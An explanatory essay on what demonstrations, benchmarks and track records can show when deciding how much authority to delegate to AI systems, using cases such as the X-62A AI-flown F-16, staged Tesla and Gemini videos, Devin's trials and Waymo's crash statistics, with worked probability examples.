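# Demonstrations versus track records when deciding whether to delegate authority to AI

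## What does it mean to delegate authority to an AI, and what evidence can support it?

Delegating authority to an AI system means letting it decide or act without a person approving each step. Whoever grants the authority has to judge in advance how the system will behave. The evidence for that judgement comes mainly from demonstrations, in which that person watches the system succeed, and track records, which count its successes and failures over many cases.

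On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then US Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat of the X-62A VISTA, an experimental F-16 fighter that AI software can fly. For about an hour above Edwards Air Force Base in California, the AI fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot in a second F-16, and the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. According to the Associated Press report, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader*, Kendall said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. There had been only about two dozen similar flights since the first AI dogfight in September 2023.

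Both remarks about weapons come from the reporter's paraphrase. *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, the Air Force's own account by Hatch and Kozaitis, does not mention them. It adds that a safety pilot sat behind Kendall and that neither of them touched the controls during several test runs. The trip mattered because the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 pilotless AI-enabled aircraft, the first to operate by 2028, while the International Committee of the Red Cross was warning against "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software".

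### From advice to action without review

Delegation is a matter of degree. At the low end, the system gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it. Further up, the system proposes each action and waits for approval. At the high end, it acts without prior review.

Kendall's remarks are hard to place on this scale because "human oversight" can mean either that a person must approve each launch or that a person only watches and can call the attack off. In the first case the AI proposes and the person decides, while in the second the AI decides. The military calls the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, used the "on the loop" label for later tests in which an AI agent flies an F-16 converted from a standard fleet aircraft.

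Researchers have divided the scale into more levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk. An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as answering questions. The scheme traces the practice of dividing autonomy into levels back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. It borrows its five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the role left to the user and applies the same example request to each, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

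- **Operator:** the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and the user comments on its plan and its sources.
- **Approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
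- **Observer:** the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and otherwise waits for the finished report.

Despite the name, an "approver" lets most of the AI's actions go ahead without seeing them, so the user has already delegated authority well below the top of the scale.

Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent can do. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, narrow job. If that is right, a test score can inform the decision about how much authority to give a system but cannot settle it.

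In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task. They point out that the agent also gets discretion over the method, because people give it loose instructions such as "fix a piece of code". An agent can therefore finish the job in a way its user would never have allowed, so it isn't obvious what should count as a success. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) hold that delegation must also assign responsibility, so that somebody is accountable for the outcome. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

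### Demonstrations, track records and benchmarks

A demonstration is one performance, or a few, in front of the person who decides. Whoever stages it usually also chooses what to show. In 1984, for example, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, drove a diesel train at a hundred miles an hour into one of its fuel containers while television cameras filmed. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, as explaining that the public would not take the experts' word and wanted "to see you actually do it". Millions watched, and Marshall presented the result as proof that the containers were safe. Kendall's flight was similar in that the Associated Press described its purpose as partly a public statement of confidence. But Kendall, who sat in the front seat, also ran the service that would be buying the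 aircraft.

A track record is a count of successes and failures over a known number of comparable cases. Its exposure is the number of tasks, hours or miles it covers. The reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to predict the next one.

By this definition, "about two dozen flights" is an exposure and not yet a track record, because it leaves out how many flights went wrong and what counted as going wrong. Even with no failures, two dozen flights could not rule out a failure rate of about one in eight. The reference class is also awkward. The Associated Press reported that the team was testing several versions of the AI and that the programs were learning from each engagement, so a flight by one version is only rough evidence of how the next will perform. A mock dogfight is also a different task from deciding whether to fire on a real target.

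The count has since grown. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. These results can contribute to a track record if the number of attempts is reported alongside the number of intercepts.

Benchmark scores fall between a demonstration and a track record. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share that the system gets right. Feng and colleagues mention OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on ordinary computer programs, and TheAgentCompany, which has 175 modelled on the work of a software company's employees. Like a track record, a benchmark score includes the failures and is out of a known total. But somebody built or picked the tasks, as with a demonstration, and the test conditions may differ from those of actual use.

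The X-62A programme trained its software on millions of data points in a simulator before flying it, then fed the results of real flights back into the simulator. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told the Associated Press that "it's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

### Capability and reliability, trust and reliance

Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes. Reliability is how consistently it does the task correctly under the conditions of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average score can fail to distinguish the two. For example, two agents can both score 50% when one solves the same half of the tasks every time and the other solves any given task on half of its attempts. A user can learn which tasks to delegate to the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

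Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into four parts, which they draw from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result.
- **Robustness:** whether performance holds up when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures do.

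They treat all four as independent of raw capability, so an agent that fails a task on every run gets full marks for consistent outcomes on that task. Someone deciding whether to delegate wants both consistency and correctness, so "reliability" has to include both.

Trust also differs from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system or handing it the task. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Kendall's remark about weapons expressed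 trust, while flying in the aircraft was reliance, though with a safety pilot in the back.

Trusting an AI system is different from delegating authority to it, and many studies ask people how much they trust a system without observing what they would let it do.

### How much authority is the right amount?

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, distinguishes two mistakes in delegation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. In one case of misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators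 in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The term is useful here because the person who grants authority to an AI is often not the person who has to work beside it.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. (They write of the automation's "capabilities", but in the terms defined above, trust should match reliability.) They use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in reliability. A manager who is equally comfortable with a system that fails one time in ten and one that fails one time in a thousand has trust with poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied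 to particular functions and moments. A person with highly specific trust might rely on the X-62A's software to hold a turn at five times the force of gravity, reserve judgement on whether it can choose the right moment to shoot, and reassess that trust after each software update.

According to *Flying* magazine's *Air Force Secretary Gets in Cockpit of Self-Flying Fighter Plane*, the programme behind the flights relied on the idea that if AI could cope with dogfighting, one of the most dangerous settings in combat, pilots could trust it with less dangerous manoeuvres. That inference from hard flying to easier flying may well be sound. Going from flying to the use of weapons is a longer step, because it is a different kind of task.

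Calibrated delegation, which concerns acts rather than attitudes, means granting a system as much authority as its actual reliability and the stakes justify. The stakes matter because the same failure rate can be acceptable for one task and intolerable for another. Suppose that a system errs once in 1,000 actions, and that a person can check an action for $2 and never misses an error. Checking 1,000 actions then costs $2,000 and prevents one error on average, so review is worth paying for only if an error costs more than $2,000.

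Real tasks seldom come with prices like that, but some of the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list help when prices are missing. Criticality is how bad a failure would be. Reversibility is how far one can undo the effects: a person can discard a drafted email but cannot recall one that has been sent. Verifiability is how easily one can check the result. Where checking is easy and conclusive, as with a formal mathematical proof, the delegator needs little evidence about the system because they can check each output. A missile launch is highly critical and irreversible, so checking the decision after the launch is too late.

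Giving up review also changes what the evidence must support. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance case by case, as accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who delegates can't judge each case this way, so they must decide in advance whether to trust the system in all of them, including those nobody thought of. Evidence about the system must then replace inspection of each action.

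Which evidence should influence the decision to delegate depends on what one success, or a thousand, allows anyone to conclude about the next case. Only experiments and observation of people and organisations can establish which evidence actually influences it. A common view is that decision-makers should rely on statistics but are won over by vivid demonstrations. Kendall's flight is not a clear example of this, because Hatch and Kozaitis quote him as saying that it "reinforced my belief" in the progress of autonomous military aviation. He already held that belief before the flight, and we cannot tell from the flight alone what led him to it.

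## What can one successful demonstration prove?

A successful demonstration proves that the system can do the task at least once, under the conditions of the demonstration. It is much weaker evidence about how often the system would succeed on the next hundred tasks, which is what someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know.

One successful demonstration is weak evidence that an AI system is good, and it is weaker the more easily a bad system could have produced the same success. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

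Suppose a buyer thinks a system is equally likely to be reliable, succeeding 99% of the time, or unreliable, succeeding 30% of the time. The seller announces a single trial, and the system succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3, so the buyer's even odds become 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% probability that the system is reliable. That is well above the initial 50%, but it leaves almost one chance in four that the system fails 70% of the time.

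Now suppose the seller made ten attempts in private and showed the buyer only the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. AI researchers call this pass@k, and they write pass^k for the chance that all k attempts succeed. With ten attempts, the unreliable system produces at least one success 97% of the time, and the reliable system practically always does. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.03, so the buyer should put the probability that the system is reliable at about 51%.

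| Attempts made, best one shown | Chance that the unreliable system yields a success | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 2 | 51% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

Buyers seldom know how many attempts the seller made. A buyer who thinks the demonstration is equally likely to be a single attempt or the best of ten should put the probability that the system is good at about 61%. This figure assumes that sellers of good and bad systems hide attempts equally often. Sellers whose systems usually fail have more reason to hide attempts, and if they do so more often, the success is weaker evidence that the system is good.

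A seller can also guarantee a success without retakes. Suppose the unreliable system is consistent in Rabanser and colleagues' sense and solves the same 30% of tasks every time. A seller who knows which tasks those are can pick one, and the system will succeed live at the first attempt. The likelihood ratio is again about 1. A live event such as Frank Kendall's flight rules out retakes but not a favourable choice of task.

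### Tesla, Gemini and Devin

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Almost six years later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a deposition that the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand and that drivers had taken over the controls during test runs. He also said that the team had crashed a car into a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to show that it could park itself with nobody inside (Reuters, published by KSL as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*). According to Fortune (2023), neither the video nor the public comments by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, mentioned any of this.

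Tesla's filings with the California authorities give some idea of how many failures occurred in making the film. Companies that test self-driving cars in the state must report "disengagements", the occasions when a safety driver has to take control. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, found that Tesla reported 182 of them in 550 miles of autonomous driving during 2016, nearly all in four cars over one long weekend in October. Harris thought Tesla may have been filming a promotional video at the time. Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, which relies on unnamed sources, and Consumer Watchdog both say Tesla drove the miles mainly for filming.

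That is roughly one takeover every three miles. If takeovers came at random at that rate, about one in 27 ten-mile drives would finish without one. The takeovers weren't really random, since engineers could fix faults between runs and cautious drivers may have stepped in early. Still, a crew that can keep filming will eventually record a drive without a takeover, even if the system needs one every few miles on average.

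Tesla did not respond to Reuters, but Elluswamy had defended the video in the deposition, saying it was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Musk had made a similar point in private. carsales, an Australian motoring site, quotes emails obtained by Bloomberg in which he told the team that it was "fine to hardcode" parts of the demonstration because production code would replace them later, and that he would tell the world this was what the car "will" be able to do. In public, however, he wrote "Tesla drives itself", in the present tense. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reports that he also dictated the video's opening text.

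Google's demonstration of its new model, Gemini, showed a different task from the one the model had performed. In a video the company published on 6 December 2023, Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw in real time. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, shared the video with the comment that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action". According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Gemini had received still frames and typed prompts, with no live video or speech.

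Google published many of the prompts the same day, in a blog post linked from the video's description. The post, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), shows how much help the model got. In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors. TechCrunch pointed out that Gemini had needed to see all three gestures together, with the prompt "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." When shown only the fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. For a game of finding the ball under shuffled cups, the prompt included two worked swaps as examples before Gemini tried one, and Chen conceded that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right". The BBC noted that the rules of a guess-the-country game, which Gemini seemed to invent from a map in the video, had come from the prompt.

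Google responded that the video showed real prompts and outputs. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real" on stage a few days later and said that the company had shortened parts for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Even if every output was real, Gemini was answering easier questions than viewers thought. Knowing the number of hidden attempts would not correct for this, because it would only give a success rate on the easier questions.

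In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an AI agent for writing software. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented successes chosen by the company. One was a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with the line that Devin "could do those too!" The software developer Carl Brown reviewed the Upwork video and objected that the customer had asked for setup instructions, not code. He also argued that some of the bugs Devin fixed on screen were in files Devin had apparently written itself.

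The same announcement also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a random sample of issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96% without help, so this was a large advance, but Devin still failed about six times in seven.

Answer.AI, a company that builds AI tools, then tried Devin on its own work and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). The first two tasks went well. In one, Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet and guided its user through the account settings. Over a month, the team recorded 20 tasks, with 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and tasks similar to the early successes failed. Devin spent more than a day trying to set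 up several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports similar results from a user at Liquid AI, with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks.

Answer.AI's success rate of 15% is close to the 13.86% in Cognition's announcement. Some of that similarity must be coincidence, since the tasks and grading were different. But a buyer who relied on the benchmark figure would have been better prepared than one who relied on the videos.

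Cognition does not appear to have replied publicly to either critique. In a 2025 review of Devin's performance, Cognition reports that Devin was making about a third of the code changes to the company's own web application. It adds that people still need to review Devin's code because code quality "is not straightforwardly verifiable".

### When one success is enough

A single demonstration can refute a claim that something is impossible. If a system cannot do a task, its chance of success on each attempt, p, is zero, and so is its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, however large k is. Even a thousand hidden failures would therefore not weaken the refutation. The success only has to be genuine, so the Gemini edits matter here too. The video could not prove that Gemini could follow a live conversation about moving images, because it didn't show Gemini doing so.

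One success can also be enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of computer system once in every thousand attempts. Nobody would delegate security testing to it, but an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. In 5,000 independent attempts, the attacker has a better than 99% chance of getting in. A short search for a dangerous ability can easily miss it. An evaluator who tries the same break-in 100 times will see only failures about 90% of the time.

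A single success can also be convincing without a track record when anyone can easily check the output. The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point, and wherever it is non-zero, the map is reversible nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output.

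In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how he had found it with the company's AI model Fable 5. It is short enough to print:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not reversible. Anyone can check with pencil and paper that the three points go to the same place. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Checking the determinant takes more algebra, but a computer can do it.

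Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding it was harder. For a typical polynomial map of this size, keeping the determinant constant means satisfying 1,329 equations with only 360 adjustable numbers, and Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find a map that satisfies them. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They note that other computer verifications appeared on the day of the announcement.

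People can accept the counterexample without knowing how many times Fable failed first or how often it is right about mathematics in general. The check replaces the track record for this output only, so Fable's next output will need its own check.

An unreliable system becomes useful when its outputs can be checked perfectly and with little effort, because the user can keep trying until one passes. The 30% system from the earlier example would need 3.3 attempts on average. The failed attempts use time and computing power, but no errors get through.

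Most checks miss some errors. Suppose a check passes every correct output but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the system is right 30% of the time, about 90% of the outputs that pass are correct. If it is right only 1% of the time, about 17% are. How well a check can substitute for a track record therefore depends on how few errors it misses, and if it misses any, the system's own reliability also matters.

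Expert scrutiny is an imperfect check, even in mathematics. In 2004 Carolyn Dean announced a proof of the Jacobian conjecture for two variables, a case that is still open. According to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* page, the mathematician Melvin Hochster vouched for the proof after spending about a hundred hours going through every detail, but it turned out to have a flaw.

Software sits somewhere in between. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains that the benchmark marks each answer by running unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. This settles whether the code passes those tests, but not whether it is easy to maintain. Answer.AI found that a page Devin had built to show off a new colour theme only seemed to work. Changing the theme did nothing, and the colours on the screen were the defaults.

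### How to get more out of a demonstration

The simplest improvement is to let the viewer choose the tasks, ideally at random from the work the system would take over. The seller then cannot pick from the 30% of tasks that always succeed. The system also has to use the viewer's own tools and files, which is where Devin had much of its trouble.

A viewer who chooses the tasks can still be misled by stopping early. Answer.AI chose its own first two tasks, and both succeeded. In the two-hypothesis example, two announced successes would favour the reliable system by about 11 to 1. But at the success rate the team eventually recorded, two tasks would both succeed only about one time in 44. The team had either been lucky or started with easier tasks, and it could not tell which until it had tried many more.

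The seller should also declare before the first attempt how many attempts there will be, how much help the system will get and what will count as a success. Without an agreed standard, the same performance can produce very different numbers. Waymo, another company testing in California, reported only 124 disengagements for 2016, although its drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year. Harris explains that the company simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. This rule is defensible, but it makes Waymo's count hard to compare with anyone else's. Answer.AI had to make similar judgements. The user counted a set of research notes as the third success, even though the code in them was not entirely correct, because he had only wanted the general idea.

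Finally, the seller should show the failures. If the seller makes ten attempts and shows only the best, the likelihood ratio is 1.03. If the seller declares the same ten attempts in advance, shows them all and every one succeeds, the ratio is 3.3 to the tenth power, or more than 150,000 to 1 in favour of the reliable system. The whole difference comes from what the viewer knows about the other nine attempts.

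The ratio is that large only when the alternative is a system that succeeds 30% of the time. If the alternative succeeds 90% of the time, ten successes in ten attempts favour the 99% system by just 2.6 to 1. For many tasks, the decision to delegate depends on whether the system fails one time in ten or one time in a hundred, and telling those apart takes a much longer series of attempts.

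## How long must a track record be?

If a system has completed n comparable tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. A hundred tasks without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 3%, and supporting a claim that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. How low the rate needs to be depends on how bad a failure would be and how hard it is to check the system's work.

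### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it gets through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the value of p at which it reaches 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

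Even if all of the two dozen or so AI dogfights before Frank Kendall's flight went perfectly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 11.7% by the exact formula and 12.5% by the approximation. At the same confidence level, ruling out a failure rate of one in ten takes 29 trials without a failure, one in a hundred takes 299, and one in a thousand takes 2,995.

"Ruling out" a failure rate here means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a run of this length without failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system meets the target, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

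A record with failures in it can still support a claim, but it has to be longer.

| Failures seen in n tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. If a tester plans 3,000 tasks but extends the test to 4,700 after seeing one failure, the system gets two chances to pass. A system with a failure rate of one in a thousand then has a nearly 8% chance of passing, up from 5%.

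Good systems often fail such tests. A system that makes one error per 2,000 tasks is twice as good as the target, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an error. Even a system ten times better than the target will make at least one error in about a quarter of such tests.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, that somebody notices every failure, and that the system and its work stay the same. The first assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a system processes 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers, each with its own layout, and whether it makes a mistake depends only on the layout. The test then covers 30 layouts, many times each, so the upper bound on the share of layouts the system gets wrong is about 10%, not 0.1%.

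### How the stakes set the length

As in the earlier example of the $2 check, delegating is cheaper than checking when the failure rate is below c/L, where c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of a failure. By the rule of three, it takes about 3L/c tasks without a failure to show that the rate is that low.

If checking a task costs $20 and a failure costs $100,000, skipping the check saves money only when the failure rate is below 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 15,000 tasks without a failure. These figures are hypothetical, as are those in the other rows of this table.

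| Cost of a check | Loss from a failure | Failure rate must be below | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $200 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $2 | $2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $20 | $100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| $20 | $10 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |

Checking 15,000 tasks at $20 each costs $300,000, three times the loss from a single failure. This ratio is always three, because n × c = 3L, where n is the number of tasks checked, c is the cost of each check and L is the loss from one failure. An organisation that would check every task anyway gets the record at no extra cost. An organisation that has to run tests specially will recover the money only if it has many more such tasks to delegate.

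The 95% standard is also a choice. Someone who only wants to minimise average cost, and starts with no idea of the failure rate, can use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the expected failure rate after n clean tasks at 1/(n + 2). By that rule, about 5,000 clean tasks would be enough to start delegating. The other 10,000 required by the 95% standard guard against the possibility that the clean record was luck, and they matter more when a failure would be ruinous as well as expensive.

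### Driverless cars and human drivers

Traffic deaths are so rare per mile that the required record is very long. In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Their formula is the exact form of the rule of three, and at 95% confidence it gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

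A real fleet will be involved in some deaths, and its developers will want to show that it is better than human drivers, not just no worse. Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two harder versions of the question, and repeated all three versions for injuries and crashes.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures seen | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
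| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements require longer tests, and showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

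A fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, a figure that Derek Jones called "just silly" in a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND report was about the evidence needed before allowing mass use. Once 100,000 cars are on the road, someone has already made that decision. Jones's arithmetic is right, but it shows how long society would take to find out afterwards whether the decision was a good one.

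### What Waymo's miles show

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs robotaxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's own safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are derived from its percentages, and the intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the usual method for counts of rare events.

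| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals account only for chance variation in crash counts and treat the human rates as exactly known, so errors in the human benchmark would add to the uncertainty. Waymo bases that benchmark on police-reported crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police, but makes no such correction for the two more serious outcomes. The benchmark reflects how people actually drive, including drunk and distracted drivers, rather than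 how well a careful person could drive.

How robotaxis compare with human drivers depends partly on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look more than 70% worse.

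The average also combines crash types with very different results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

Quartz noted that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, partly met that demand with *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the incident descriptions in crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, covering 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

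Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. The judgements were subjective, and the mileage figures still came from Waymo. But the researchers' method was quite different from the company's, and both point to a large reduction.

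With only 64 crashes, comparisons by city or type of crash are much weaker. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had just two crashes. For crashes involving cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times as high. Although fifty million miles is a long record for crashes in general, it is too short to show whether Waymo crashes with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do.

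Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because companies do not have to report their mileage and most publish little or none. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to qualify, but without its mileage, that count doesn't show whether the fleet was safe or dangerous. The researchers want the government to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

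Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

The 271 million miles are more informative, but the result still depends on which human death rate is used for comparison. The national rate from 2013 implies about three deaths over that distance, while the human rate in the IIHS study implies about six fatal crashes. If three is the right figure, even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. If it is six, the record could include one fatal crash, but not two, and still reach that level. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries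 and does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it lacks the miles for a statistically significant result.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be far more reliable than cars. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. By the rule of three, showing that the aircraft meet the requirement would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 300 years of non-stop flying by all 1,000 aircraft.

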